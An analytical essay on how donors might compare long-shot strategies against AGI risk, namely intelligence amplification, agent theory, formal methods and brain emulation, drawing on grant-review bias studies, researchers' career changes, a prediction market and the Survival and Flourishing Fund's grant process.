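Research on grant reviewers suggests that even if backers are biased towards their own bets, ignoring them and asking only neutral people could make decisions worse. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied NIH reviewers, who often judge applications from their own area. They may know more about which of these projects are good, but may also favour them.

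Favouritism and knowledge affect decisions differently, which makes it possible to separate them. In simplified form, a project's score depends on its quality like this:

score = a + b × quality

A reviewer who favours a field raises *a*, which helps its good and bad projects alike, while one who understands the field raises *b*, which widens the gap between them.

Li also had to rule out the possibility that applicants cited by influential reviewers were simply better scientists. The review panels had permanent and temporary members, and the permanent ones had more influence. She used citations to identify which reviewers worked close to an applicant's research. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* compares applicants cited by the same total number of reviewers. Among applicants cited by two reviewers, quality was statistically similar whether both reviewers were permanent,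 both were temporary, or there was one of each. So if applicants cited by more permanent members did better, their quality was unlikely to be the reason.

Reviewers were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area. Li concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, meaning that the benefits were at least as large. Replacing these reviewers with impartial ones could therefore lower the quality of funded research.

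Some harms of favouritism appear only later. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love reports Li's concern that scientists who expect a funder to be biased against their field will put less effort into their research and applications. Li also told the American Economic Association that a clubby field can put students off entering it. A donor who relied on the supporters of one long-shot bet might similarly discourage people from developing the others.

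Reviewers sometimes give lower scores to proposals that are closer to their own expertise. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 pairings. One possible reason for the lower scores is that specialists notice more of the flaws.

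The two results may differ because the researchers measured different kinds of closeness. Li looked at whether reviewers had cited the applicant, a sign that they already found the applicant's work useful. Boudreau and colleagues compared the knowledge in a proposal with the evaluator's own. If this explains the difference, people can know a subject well without favouring it, and the bias comes from ties to particular researchers or schools. The best judge of a plan to reset a cell's epigenome would then be an embryologist who has never worked with the people proposing it.

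Evaluators also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. All four bets include highly unusual ideas, so a neutral scientific panel might undervalue them even as it corrected their backers' optimism.

Neither study measured how people judge their own projects. A reviewer has little at stake when judging a neighbouring laboratory, but a backer who concludes that their own bet is hopeless may lose a job, friends and the meaning of several years' work. The backer also probably knows only a little more about the bet than a well-informed specialist nearby. So bias may well outweigh knowledge when people assess their own bets, the reverse of what Li found for reviewers.

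### How far to discount a backer's estimate

The main reply to this charge is that a belief's origin does not show it to be false. A proof can be valid even if the mathematician chose the theorem to impress a rival. Motives for rationalising are also easy to find on every side. Employees of AI companies have a financial reason to think alignment is manageable, pessimists may enjoy belonging to the few who see the danger, and a critic who accuses both of rationalising may enjoy seeming clear-sighted. Because the accusation can be made against everyone, it cannot show which bet is best.

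The reply works well for arguments that other people can check, but less well when a backer says that some step has a 40% chance of success and cannot fully explain why. The listener then has to rely on the backer's judgement, so it matters whether the backer tends to overestimate such chances.

How much to discount an estimate therefore depends on how many of its inputs rest on the backer's word. If backers tend to raise each of these by 30%, an estimate that multiplies three of them is about 2.2 times too high, and one that multiplies seven is about 6.3 times too high. Nobody has measured the actual figure for long-shot bets, and careful people presumably inflate their inputs less. But the comparison suggests discounting a plan with a long chain of unchecked steps more heavily than one whose early steps have already worked.

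If all four groups of backers exaggerated their estimates by the same factor, the order of the bets would not change. A donor would then get a fairer ranking by asking each group only about its own bet than by asking one group about all four, because a single group might overrate its own bet and underrate the other three. In practice some groups will exaggerate more than others, so the donor should also have someone with no ties to any of them check the inputs that matter most.

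Grant-makers have biases of their own, but their reputations seldom depend on one project succeeding. One grant-maker at Open Philanthropy wrote that every time they examined a specific AI project's effects on the long-term future, they found it nearly as likely to do harm as good. They ended up funding almost entirely general work, such as producing knowledge and training people.

Backers of the same bet influence one another, so their estimates are not independent. Some forecasters reduce this problem by giving two figures, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. A donor who wants to combine several backers' estimates should ask for the first figure.

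A discount can also change which bet looks better. If a backer estimates that their own bet is ten times as valuable as a rival, but has overstated each of its five inputs by 30%, it is really less than three times as valuable. If they have also understated each of the rival's inputs by the same factor, the rival is slightly better.

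## What pessimists' careers and advice show

Forecasts, expertise, taste and rationalisation can all produce the same published argument for a bet, but they should not all produce the same career. People reveal something when they give up a field they trained in, or when they tell strangers what to work on. The table shows what each explanation predicts on four tests:

| Test | Different forecasts | Sound use of expertise | Research taste | Rationalisation |
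|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do they leave the field they trained in? | Yes, if they come to expect more from another bet | Seldom, because they would lose much of their fit | Sometimes, if they see a foothold elsewhere | Seldom, because leaving costs them skills, friends and standing |
| Do their advice and donations match their own work? | Yes, for anyone who shares the forecast, until the bet is crowded | Not always: "best for me, perhaps not for you" | Mostly for people with similar taste | Yes: "best for everyone" |
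| Do they move after bad news about their bet? | Yes | Only if the news outweighs their advantage in fit | Slowly, once the work stops looking promising | No, they find new reasons to stay |
| Do they rate their bet above what informed outsiders do? | Yes, where they can name the forecast in dispute | No | Yes, without being able to say fully why | Yes, whatever the outsiders bring up |

No single test separates all four. Someone who honestly believes amplification is the only way out will recommend it to everyone, and so will someone who is rationalising, but the two should react differently to bad news. The rating test is the weakest, because even without bias, the people who choose a bet are the ones who rate it most highly.

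### From agent theory to genetics

Benson-Tilsen has moved furthest from his training. According to Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he took a mathematics degree at Chicago, went on leave from a doctoral programme in logic at Berkeley and joined MIRI in June 2017 to work on rational agency. He had already collaborated on *Logical Induction*. He now describes himself on a funding site as "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement". Some of his mathematics is still useful, since he has simulated how far different methods of genetic selection could go. But a logician has no special advantage in resetting a cell's epigenome, and he says he is not a trained biologist.

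A person following expertise or comfort would probably have kept working on theory. Money does not explain the move either, since Benson-Tilsen reported in *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses* that the project had raised nothing so far and that he was living on "meager personal savings".

His advice comes closer to "best for everyone". In *New cause area* he tells effective altruists that neglecting amplification is a big mistake. If the movement has quietly decided against it, he thinks it owes the public a statement. But he doesn't rule out other work. A reader said that a charity working against lead poisoning could raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. He replied that, if so, this should be another high priority, though it would not produce the exceptionally clever people he thinks humanity needs. In 2025 he also wrote detailed advice for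 newcomers to alignment theory, the field he had left.

He clearly changed course after bad news about agent theory, but it is harder to judge how he treats bad news about amplification. In 2025, writing as tsvibt, he answered the objection that many of the cleverer people would build AGI by saying that a society which steers its cleverest people into dangerous work has a deep problem, and that solving it might take more brainpower. He gave similar answers to people who said that the world needs wisdom more than intelligence, or that it needs stronger social disapproval of AGI research, writing that both are difficult cognitive tasks. An argument that can turn almost any objection into another reason for the bet is hard to refute, and it would be very useful to someone who was rationalising.

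In the same essay he doubted the sincerity of people who say amplification would increase the risk. He argued that if they really believed society turns intelligence to bad ends, they should be spending all their time fixing that. This is unfair, because a critic can think a plan is harmful without having a better one or any talent for reforming society.

But he has also done things that a rationaliser would avoid. He wrote a second part about why amplification might hurt, and in *New cause area* he says he is still thinking about it. He offers to pay an expert in genetics or stem-cell biology, nominated by a sceptical reader, to examine his technical case. He has already paid for some checks of this kind and says they did not fully satisfy him. Letting a sceptic nominate the expert is a good safeguard, but a biologist can only check whether the technology is feasible and whether money would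 speed it up, not whether the children would prevent a catastrophe.

Kaarel Hänni, commenting on the funding page *human intelligence amplification @ Berkeley Genomics Project*, argued that people should keep making themselves smarter indefinitely instead of trying to build a superhuman mind that stays kind. Benson-Tilsen thanked him for his offer of support but said he was unsure whether he agreed with the strategy. This is a further, smaller sign that Benson-Tilsen was not just looking for arguments for his project, since he would then have accepted Hänni's.

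His own account of self-deception gives the best reason to stay cautious. In 2025, explaining why AI researchers ignore danger, he wrote that people easily fool themselves about things that are abstract, twenty years away or hard to check, and seldom about things that are concrete and near. The benefits of reprogenetics are also abstract, at least twenty years away and hard to check.

### From enhancement to alignment

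Nathan Helm-Burger moved in nearly the opposite direction. As a graduate student he worked on using genetic modification to make adults smarter, partly hoping they would solve alignment. Posting as nathanhb, he recalled concluding "eventually, reluctantly" that this was possible but that nobody could do it before AGI, given the legal limits on experiments and the shortage of money. According to Foresight Institute's *Nathan Helm-Burger*, he trained in neuroscience, then spent five years in industry as a data scientist and machine-learning engineer before turning to AI alignment.

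A forecast seems to have driven this choice. Helm-Burger still believed in the science and had hoped it would work, so he had good reason to keep making time for it. But he has said he strongly expects a critical tipping point in less than ten years. He and Benson-Tilsen agree that genetic enhancement could work and disagree mainly about how long there is to do it, as we would expect if the forecast drove his choice. His expertise could also explain it, because by the time he entered alignment he had spent five years acquiring the skills that most alignment jobs require.

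His advice about a different project is easier to interpret. He is a former neuroscientist who strongly favours preserving brains chemically, and he hopes to preserve his own and his family's. He has some relevant expertise and could easily argue for funding the project, yet he does not encourage people to donate to it, because he thinks the benefit is tiny compared with reducing the risk of extinction.

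A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's 2024 overview of amplification methods described a similar career change, moving to alignment after a few years of intense research on enhancement. This may be Helm-Burger again, so it should not be counted as a second case. The commenter thought germline engineering could do a great deal over several generations, but that there wasn't enough time for even one. The commenter also thought Benson-Tilsen had underrated brain-computer interfaces and underestimated how hard it is to wire new tissue correctly into an adult brain. The higher rating for brain-computer interfaces suggests that the commenter had not simply turned against enhancement.

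### Recommending work that one does not do

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend work in biology but don't do it themselves. According to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, Soares worked at Microsoft and Google before he became known for alignment research, including work on decision theory and how to teach an AI system human values. Neither he nor Yudkowsky has retrained as a geneticist, and they leave amplification to other people while they argue in public for a halt.

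Yudkowsky's advice also reflects his pessimism about his own field. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that if unenhanced researchers get a hundred years to work on alignment, the community "picks out a plausible-sounding non-solution and kills everyone" at the end. According to another reader's summary of an exchange with Kosoy, Yudkowsky said that people should stop trying to produce alignment theory directly and build augmented humans instead. When Kosoy asked how the augmented humans would then go about it, he replied that this was for them to work out.

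Rationalisation is a poor explanation, because these two people had spent much of their careers on alignment theory and still came to rate it below a field in which they have no standing. Sound use of expertise is a better one, because they are experienced at writing and arguing about AI risk, so their personal fit for campaigning is high, and they can leave the biology to biologists. They also changed course after losing confidence in the theory team that MIRI was sponsoring.

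Still, it is easy to recommend a field that one will never have to work in. Amplification also makes a call for a halt more attractive, because it gives people something to hope for when the halt ends. When MIRI and its theory team parted, one reader asked why an organisation that wanted more time would stop supporting research that could use it. Even exceptionally clever children, the reader argued, would want as much earlier work as possible to build on. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the research was too slow to add much to what such children could do for themselves. Large donations to amplification, at the expense of their own campaign, would be stronger evidence of their views than their advice is.

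Another participant in a discussion about alignment theory ranked enhancing human intelligence above the work he was defending. He thought the field had made very good progress for its size, listed a decade of results to support this, and wrote that he would be quite optimistic if it had another hundred years. Even then, he would prefer to start by enhancing human intelligence, which he called the optimal move. He thought the real obstacle was the lack of time. His ranking depends on his forecast, and he does not seem to have adjusted it to favor the field he knows best.

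### Dalrymple's changes of bet

Dalrymple has worked on more of the bets than anyone else considered here. His forum profile, under the name davidad, lists graduate study at MIT, biophysics at Harvard, and research posts at Oxford and Protocol Labs, a software company. Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) describes Nemaload, his attempt to emulate the worm *C. elegans*. He planned to use light to switch neurons in living worms on and off thousands of times, and to record how the rest of the nervous system responded. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025.

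Dalrymple's forecast was too optimistic, and it is one of the few forecasts by backers of long-shot bets whose date has passed. He later said he had been overconfident about the technology and even more overconfident that other people would continue the work. By his account, very little happened between 2014 and 2017. One missed forecast is weak evidence about his judgement today, but it is a reason to check a backer's timetable with people outside the project. Leahy and others had similar doubts about his timetable for formal methods.

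Dalrymple seems to have left Nemaload more because of money than because his forecast had changed. He needed about a million dollars. Larry Page gave him about $10,000 and Peter Thiel about $100,000, but then Thiel lost interest. University laboratories had little reason to take over, because the project required advances in half a dozen fields at once, partial results would not have made good papers, and a worm's brain was of little use for studying human disease. Dalrymple thought a supervisor who cared about a young scientist's career would have had a duty to steer them away from the project.

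He remained interested in emulation, and in 2023, while developing his formal-methods programme, he presented a new plan for uploading human brains. Several researchers examined it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, and one of them thought the main obstacle would be labelling the proteins in a neuron's membrane so that a scanner could tell them apart. Dalrymple has also volunteered many times that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form new memories, which is a serious weakness in a plan for producing alignment researchers.

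Dalrymple's route to formal methods began when he stopped believing that very intelligent machines would also be wise. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had assumed this for ten or fifteen years after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the age of eight. He changed his mind when AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without studying any human games, beat a predecessor that had learned from them. He concluded that an AI system could become extremely capable without absorbing anything from people. He then studied philosophy at Oxford, looking for a way to train machines towards wisdom, but could not turn the idea into something a training algorithm could use, and went back to containment and proofs.

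His latest move also came after a change of belief. He had tested each new language model for signs of wisdom and found none until 2025, when two models impressed him. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* records that by late January 2026 he was saying publicly that some systems were already aligned well enough to be worth working with. He gave up the formal-methods programme in the following months. He still calls that work technically feasible and did not disparage it to justify leaving.

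The order of events supports the forecast view, but it does not rule out taste. Dalrymple has ended up close to the belief he held as a child, working on a question he had set aside at Oxford. He says the empirical evidence for his optimism about AI systems is real but "not as significant as my non empirical vibes". A sceptic could say that he spent years waiting for a justification to return to his favourite problem, but would also have to explain why he first reported that so many models were disappointing.

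### People who stayed, and people who arrived from elsewhere

Kosoy and Wentworth have stayed with agent theory through MIRI's loss of confidence and several years of shortening AGI forecasts. This is compatible with every explanation, including that they are rationalising. Years of specialised work have raised their personal fit, so they may be right to stay. New theorems have also given them good news.

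Wentworth's advice provides a little more evidence. He urges people to work on the hard parts of alignment and thinks physicists are especially likely to find a way to tackle them, so he recommends his approach most strongly to people like himself. We would expect this whether his choice came from taste or from expertise. He has also been more hopeful about agent theory than Yudkowsky and Soares, but their dispute is about how fast the theory can advance, so the difference alone doesn't show that he is biased.

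Steven Byrnes told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he is a physicist by training and took up AI safety as a hobby in about 2018 or 2019. He wondered whether future AI systems might work like the brain and taught himself neuroscience to find out. A grant in about 2021 let him work on the question full time, but he had already chosen the subject without funding.

Byrnes is also a useful outside judge of brain emulation, because he knows a lot about brains and wants to apply that knowledge to AI safety. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he explains why he doubts that anyone can copy a brain into a computer without first understanding how it works. He associates the more hopeful view with Dalrymple, but says he may have misunderstood it. His pessimism suggests that studying brains isn't enough to make people overrate emulation. He doubts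 one particular step, so a backer can answer him with an experiment.

Companies are harder to assess for bias than individuals. In December 2023, AE Studio published an alignment agenda titled "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach", and two of its leaders, Judd Rosenblatt and Mike Vaiana, discussed the work in The Cognitive Revolution's *Biologically Inspired AI Alignment*. The agenda linked to *We have to Upgrade*, a post arguing that enhancing human minds could help with alignment if done on a large scale before AGI. A firm with experience of brain-computer interfaces would have an interest in such an agenda, but a company that sincerely wanted to try ideas others had ignored would also start with those its staff could carry out. The term "neglected approaches" could cover almost any speciality, so finding a firm's own field on the list would not be strong evidence of bias.

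### How the cases score

The main cases come out as follows:

| Case | Left their field? | Advice matches own work? | Moved after bad news? | Rates own bet above outsiders? | Best explanation, and the main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | Yes, logic for genetics | Mostly | Yes on agent theory, unclear on amplification | Yes, but pays for outside checks | Forecasts, though deference may have shaped them |
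| Helm-Burger | Yes, neuroscience for AI | No, in the case of brain preservation | Yes | Unclear | Forecasts, though he had already retrained |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No, but they turned from theory to campaigning | No, they recommend biology | Yes | No, in the case of agent theory | Expertise, though the advice costs them little |
| Dalrymple | Several times | Unclear | Yes on formal methods; money ran out on the worm | Yes on timetables | Forecasts, though taste may explain where he went |
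| Kosoy and Wentworth | No | Partly, for Wentworth | No, but they also had good news | Yes, for Wentworth | Expertise or taste, with rationalisation still possible |
| Byrnes | Yes, physics for neuroscience | Unclear | No clear test | He is the outsider on emulation | Forecasts or taste |

Most of the people in the table either changed fields or recommend one they do not work in. This counts against the simplest version of the rationalisation view, in which people train in a subject and then invent reasons why it will save the world. A subtler version could still be true: people may judge a bet honestly once they have left it but be biased about the one they hold now. Benson-Tilsen judged agent theory harshly and is more generous to amplification, and Yudkowsky and Soares are harsh about a bet they no longer depend on. The bad-news test is therefore informative only when the news concerns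 a person's present bet.

### Deference

Some pessimists may back a bet mainly because someone they trust does. Benson-Tilsen is unusually open about this. He listed Yudkowsky's opinion first among his reasons for thinking that amplification lowers the risk from AGI, and called Yudkowsky the best thinker on strategy for reducing it. He added that almost everyone else whose thoughts on the subject he somewhat trusts also seems to favour amplification.

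Deferring to someone with better judgement can be sensible, because few people could check every step from stem cells to international treaties, and a newcomer who relied on no one would learn very slowly. But people tend to trust those they already agree with. If Benson-Tilsen trusts thinkers partly because they see the value of human intelligence, it is not surprising that most of them favour increasing it.

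Deference also makes a bet look better supported than it is. Suppose an onlooker gives amplification a 10% chance of being the best bet, or odds of 1 to 9. Five respected people then endorse it, each of whom would be twice as likely to do so if it were the best bet than if it were not. If they judged independently, the odds rise by a factor of 2⁵, to 32 to 9, or a probability of 78%. If four of them were following the fifth, the odds only double, to 2 to 9, or 18%.

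Unlike the other explanations, deference implies that people who have worked together should favor the same bets, whatever they trained in, and should change bets when the person they follow does. Benson-Tilsen partly fits this pattern. He spent seven years at MIRI, left an approach its leaders had lost confidence in, and now backs the one they recommend.

He does not follow them on everything. He sets a much higher target for intelligence than their book's website does, and he argues that amplification is worth speeding up even without the halt they tie it to. He also worked through the alternatives before settling on reprogenetics. His own research persuaded him how to produce cleverer people, though he may have inherited the belief that they are the way out through deference. Someone who already knows Yudkowsky's opinion should therefore treat Benson-Tilsen's view of the biology as new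 evidence, but his view of the overall strategy as largely the same evidence again.

### What a few careers can establish

These cases are too few, and too carefully selected, to show how common each explanation is. People who publicly change their minds write about it, and others remember them. If 200 people worked on long-shot bets and only ten had ever left their original field, a list of notable careers might still consist mostly of those ten. The cases show that some pessimists give up a bet when their beliefs change, but not that most would.

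People who quietly left alignment are also missing, as are those who wanted to change bets but could not afford to. Helm-Burger's first plan ran into legal limits and a lack of money, and Nemaload ran out of funding. If donors and regulators close off some options, where people end up is weaker evidence of which bets they thought best.

People who change fields can also rationalise their choice. Someone who has given up seven years of work and spent their savings on a new field has a strong motive to believe that the sacrifice was worth it. Most of these people described their reasons after they had moved, when they already had a decision to justify.

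A survey could avoid some of these problems if it asked every researcher in a field, including those who never write in public, about their training, their forecasts and how they rate each of the four bets. The most useful question would be where they would send a million dollars if none of it could go to their own bet or their friends. Funders could also ask applicants to write down, before they receive any money, what result within two years would make them leave, which would give the bad-news test something definite to check.

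## Attempts to compare the bets on one scale

A pessimist choosing among the bets by expected value would need a figure for each in the same unit, such as how many percentage points another million dollars would take off the risk of catastrophe. Nobody seems to have published such figures for all four bets. The nearest attempts are one backer's own estimates, a betting market on how AGI might turn out well, and grant rounds in which evaluators divide a donor's money among applicants.

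### Standard deviations as a common unit

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, opened his 2024 overview of amplification methods with a table that compares brain emulation with the biological methods. He warned repeatedly that the numbers were made up, but writing guesses down lets other people dispute them. One reader told him that emulation looked closer than the table indicated, and cited an estimate of 48% by 2039 from Manifold, a betting site that uses play money. Another replied that Manifold is weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because its users have strong incentives to bet on questions that pay out soon.

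They were arguing only about when emulation will arrive, which is one input to its value. In the text below the table, Benson-Tilsen compares several methods by how many standard deviations of cognitive ability they might add. This works for comparing adult gene editing with germline engineering, but it can't be applied to a theorem about agency or a verified operating system. It also suits emulation poorly, because a thousand copies of an ordinary researcher, each running at ten times normal speed, might achieve a great deal even though none of them has above-average cognitive ability.

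To turn standard deviations into a reduction in risk, we would need to know how much more likely people at a given level are to solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen treats this as an open question. In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026), he lists the effect of strong amplification on the risk from AGI among the topics he would like to see funded, and says his own essays on it "leave a lot of work to be done".

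The discussion under the overview includes a rough cost estimate. According to a reply that is apparently his, around a billion dollars and a good deal of research talent would make very high intelligence for future children possible in several years instead of several decades. Such estimates are rare for long-shot bets, since backers more often say how much money they need than how much sooner it would bring success.

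### What finishing sooner is worth

Benson-Tilsen has also proposed a rule that does use the right unit. Writing as tsvibt, in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), he supposed that some plan would prevent AGI from destroying the world once it was complete, and asked how much it would help to complete it n years earlier. His answer is that the probability of ruin falls by roughly:

f × n

Here f is the probability per year of ruin arriving around the time the plan would finish. The rule is a shortcut for the earlier calculation of how much amplification would gain by being ready in 40 years instead of 50.

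The full version allows for not knowing how long the plan will take:

Benefit = ∫ g(t) × [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt

The function g(t) describes how likely the plan is to take t years once it starts, F is the probability that ruin has occurred by a given year, and s₁ and s₂ are the earlier and later starting dates.

At f = 0.3%, ten years are worth three percentage points. Benson-Tilsen's worked example has a similar value of f, even though it uses a 5% chance of ruin each year, given survival until then. In the example, nobody solves alignment for the first twenty years after an amplification method appears. The amplified people then complete ten stages of research, which take two years each on average, so the typical solution comes forty years after the method.

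If the method appeared in ten years, the solution would come in about year 50, and if it appeared in twenty, in about year 60. The chance of reaching year 50 without ruin is 8%, so the probability that ruin arrives in the following year is 5% of 8%, or 0.4%. By year 60, that yearly probability has fallen to 0.2%. Benson-Tilsen's full calculation gives a gain of 3.2 points, close to the simple rule's result.

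In his other results, the gain varies with the dates and the yearly risk. Having the method in five years instead of fifteen is worth 4.2 percentage points. Having it in ten years instead of fifteen is worth 1.8 points at a 5% yearly risk and 3.1 points at 3%, because a lower yearly risk leaves more probability in the distant years. His simplified estimate is a half or a third of a percentage point for each year gained.

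The rule isn't specific to amplification, so backers of other bets could use it too. In the same model, gaining a year on a plan is worth 3.9 points if the plan would finish in five years and 0.4 points if it would finish in fifty. A backer of the slower plan would have to show that it was about ten times as likely to work, or that a year of progress on it took about a tenth of the resources.

Like that calculation, the rule assumes that the plan works once complete and that ruin is certain without it. Benson-Tilsen told readers to scale the numbers down for the chance that either assumption is wrong. When a reader of his 2026 post asked whether amplification could arrive in time to matter, he replied that alignment is probably extremely difficult, and that more brainpower would give people a better chance, "though maybe not a high chance". If that chance is one in three, and things have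 a 50% chance of going well without the plan, the three points become half a point.

The rule also assumes that the plan does not affect when AGI arrives. This is roughly true of a genetics laboratory, at least until the children grow up. It may be false for emulation, if Benson-Tilsen is right about partly working emulations. Work that brought emulation forward by ten years might then bring ruin forward too, and f × n would be positive even though the work was harmful. The rule cannot be used to value a campaign for a halt either, because the purpose of such a campaign is to change when AGI arrives.

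Even with these corrections, the rule estimates the value of bringing an approach forward by a year but not how much that would cost. If a billion dollars brought amplification forward by ten years, the uncorrected gain of three points would come to 0.003 points per million dollars. A donor cannot compare this with a figure for agent theory, because no theorist appears to have estimated how many years a million dollars would save.

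### A betting market on good outcomes

A market avoids relying on one backer, because anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it. Yudkowsky's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a question on Manifold, asks traders for the reason things went well, supposing that they do. These were the prices on 25 March 2026 of the options nearest to the four bets, and of three that depend on mainstream methods:

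| Option, shortened | Price | Nearest approach |
|---|---|---|
| A worldwide halt lasts until augmentation, uploading or some other way out is ready | 7% | Amplification and brain emulation together |
| A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes deep learning | 9% | Agent theory or formal methods, if either led to one |
| A long delay and a tremendous effort get alignment solved first | 5% | Agent theory, perhaps |
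| Training an AI system on human data and rewarding niceness "just works" | 17% | Mainstream |
| Ordinary alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 15% | Mainstream |
| AI systems do the alignment research successfully | 13% | Mainstream |

The first option combines amplification with emulation and makes both depend on a halt, so the price cannot show which one traders prefer. No option mentions formal methods or agent theory. The new kind of AI in the second option might come from either field, but it might equally come from a company with no knowledge of them.

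The traders are evidently not pessimists, since they put 45% on the three mainstream options and 21% on the other three. A pessimist could remove the mainstream options and rescale the rest, which would raise the first option to about 13% and the second to about 17%. This works only if the pessimist agrees with the traders about everything else. Someone who thinks mainstream methods will fail probably disagrees with them about whether governments would agree to a halt.

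The market's prices have changed considerably since it opened. In *Arguably the most important topic*, an early forum discussion of the market, a reader regrouped the options, which gave about 9% to training that "just works" and about 8% to AI systems doing the research. The catch-all option fell from roughly 22% then to 8% by March 2026. The shift towards mainstream options may reflect real news about AI, but the catch-all changes meaning whenever someone adds an option, so the early and late prices are not strictly comparable.

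One option, a joke, is that reality will be very impressed by an argument that lists many separate ways for things to go well. This cannot be the reason for a good outcome, yet it stood at 3%, above four of the serious options, which gives some idea of how noisy the prices are. Few traders will bother to push such a price down to zero, because betting against it gains only about 3% on the stake and might take decades to settle. They could use the same play money on questions that settle next month. If prices can be wrong by three points for this reason alone, the difference between 5% and 9% means little.

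Yudkowsky warns on the page that people give a possibility more total probability when they are asked about its parts separately. He had thought of fifteen stories about how things could go well, and points out that this gives readers fifteen chances to overrate one. The same bias affects the bets. If he had listed augmentation and uploading as separate options, their combined price would probably have been higher.

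Nobody would collect anything from the market if things went badly, and even in a good future it would be difficult to decide which bets should pay out. Suppose a halt gave researchers fifty years, amplified people used the time to develop a theory of agency, and engineers used the theory to build a new and safer kind of AI. At least three options could fairly be credited with the success.

A good outcome here also requires that existing people escape death and other awful fates, and that the future reach at least 20% of the best value it could have had. One reader objected that a future with a millionth of that share would still feel great to the people in it. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that the threshold was "Arbitrary and personal". Under this definition, a bet that was good at keeping people alive but left them only a small part of the universe would get no credit.

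The larger problem for anyone choosing a bet is that a price measures only a route's share of the good outcomes. Multiplying the price by the probability of a good outcome gives the route's absolute contribution. If that probability were 20%, the halt followed by augmentation or uploading would contribute 1.4 percentage points. But that figure includes work that people will do anyway, and another researcher adds only the difference their own work makes.

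An option's price can be a poor guide to how much working on it would help. The option that the path to superintelligence is naturally slow and gradual is priced at 8%, higher than the halt, but nobody can make it more likely by working on it. A route priced at 1% might depend entirely on ten people, and an eleventh could matter a great deal.

### How a grant round compares projects

Grant-makers have to judge directly what extra effort on each project is worth, since money given to one project can't go to another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, on where to give. Its method is the closest thing to a common scale that anyone uses to fund several of these bets.

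The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* describes how the fund uses simulation (the “S”) to allocate grants. For each application, evaluators called recommenders each draw a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to determine how much money each one directs. Software then simulates giving the money away a little at a time, always to the project where the recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good. The recommenders discuss the results over several meetings and adjust their curves, and the funder has the final say.

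The simplest curve is a straight line:

u(x) = m × (1 − x / X)

Here m is the value of the first dollar, x is the amount already given, and X is the amount at which further money does no good. Suppose that one project has m = 10 and X = $500,000, and another has m = 5 and X = $2 million. If the budget runs out when the next dollar to either project is worth 2, the first project gets $400,000 and the second gets $1.2 million. The second receives three times as much even though its first dollar is worth half as much. The size of a grant therefore depends heavily on how much money a project can use, and the last dollar given to each project does about equal good.

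In 2025, projects related to several of the bets competed in a single round. Its recommenders worked in three groups: a main track with six members, and tracks on freedom and fairness with three each. The software also averaged everyone's curves to create a simulated extra recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives these figures, in thousands of dollars:

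| Recipient | Nearest bet | Main track | Freedom track | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | Agent theory | 251 | 195 | 147 | 593 |
| John Wentworth | Agent theory | 108 | 120 | 30 | 258 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, two projects | Agent theory | 43 | 161 | 40 | 244 |
| David Lorell | Agent theory | 80 | 110 | 40 | 230 |
| CORAL, Kosoy's group | Agent theory | 47 | 71 | 22 | 140 |
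| Ovelle Bio, a fertility start-up | Amplification, indirectly | 559 | 0 | 108 | 667 |
| Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians | Formal methods, perhaps | 7 | 211 | 2 | 220 |

The fairness track gave none of them anything. No recipient in the round appears to work mainly on brain emulation.

The recommenders did not agree on how to rank the bets, and the two tracks' grants suggest opposite preferences between agent theory and amplification. The main track gave Ovelle $559,000 and the five agent-theory recipients $529,000 in total, while the freedom track gave those five $657,000 and Ovelle nothing. The freedom track also gave Topos thirty times as much as the main track did.

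Some of this may be unrelated to how promising the bets are. Recommenders on the freedom track were looking especially for projects that protect liberty from concentrated power, though the fund notes that people often crossed the boundaries between tracks. The freedom track's recommenders may also have left Ovelle to the main track because it was already doing well there. Support for Ovelle is also weak evidence about amplification, because someone could support a fertility company to help people who want children.

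Soares and Malo Bourgon, both of MIRI, were among the six recommenders on the main track. It would be useful to know how each of them rated Ovelle, since Soares publicly recommends amplification and this was a chance to direct money towards it. The fund publishes only totals by track, so their individual curves are not public.

The curves would be more informative than the grants, because they show how much each recommender thinks another dollar would achieve. But they have no fixed unit. The software uses only the relative heights of one person's curves, so a recommender could multiply them all by ten without changing where the money goes. Recommenders may also have different outcomes in mind, such as extinction risk or political freedom. They don't have to state how likely a project is to succeed, or what would follow if it did.

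Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, object to funding methods that leave such judgements implicit, and propose that science funders forecast expected utility explicitly. A specialist could then dispute one step of a long-shot bet, such as the chance of resetting a cell's epigenome, without rejecting the whole ranking. But forecasting this way would take far more time than recommenders have. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who served on the freedom track in 2025, worked well beyond the required hours and still could not investigate every promising application seriously. He wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". A recommender's curve may therefore reflect little more than research taste and reputation.

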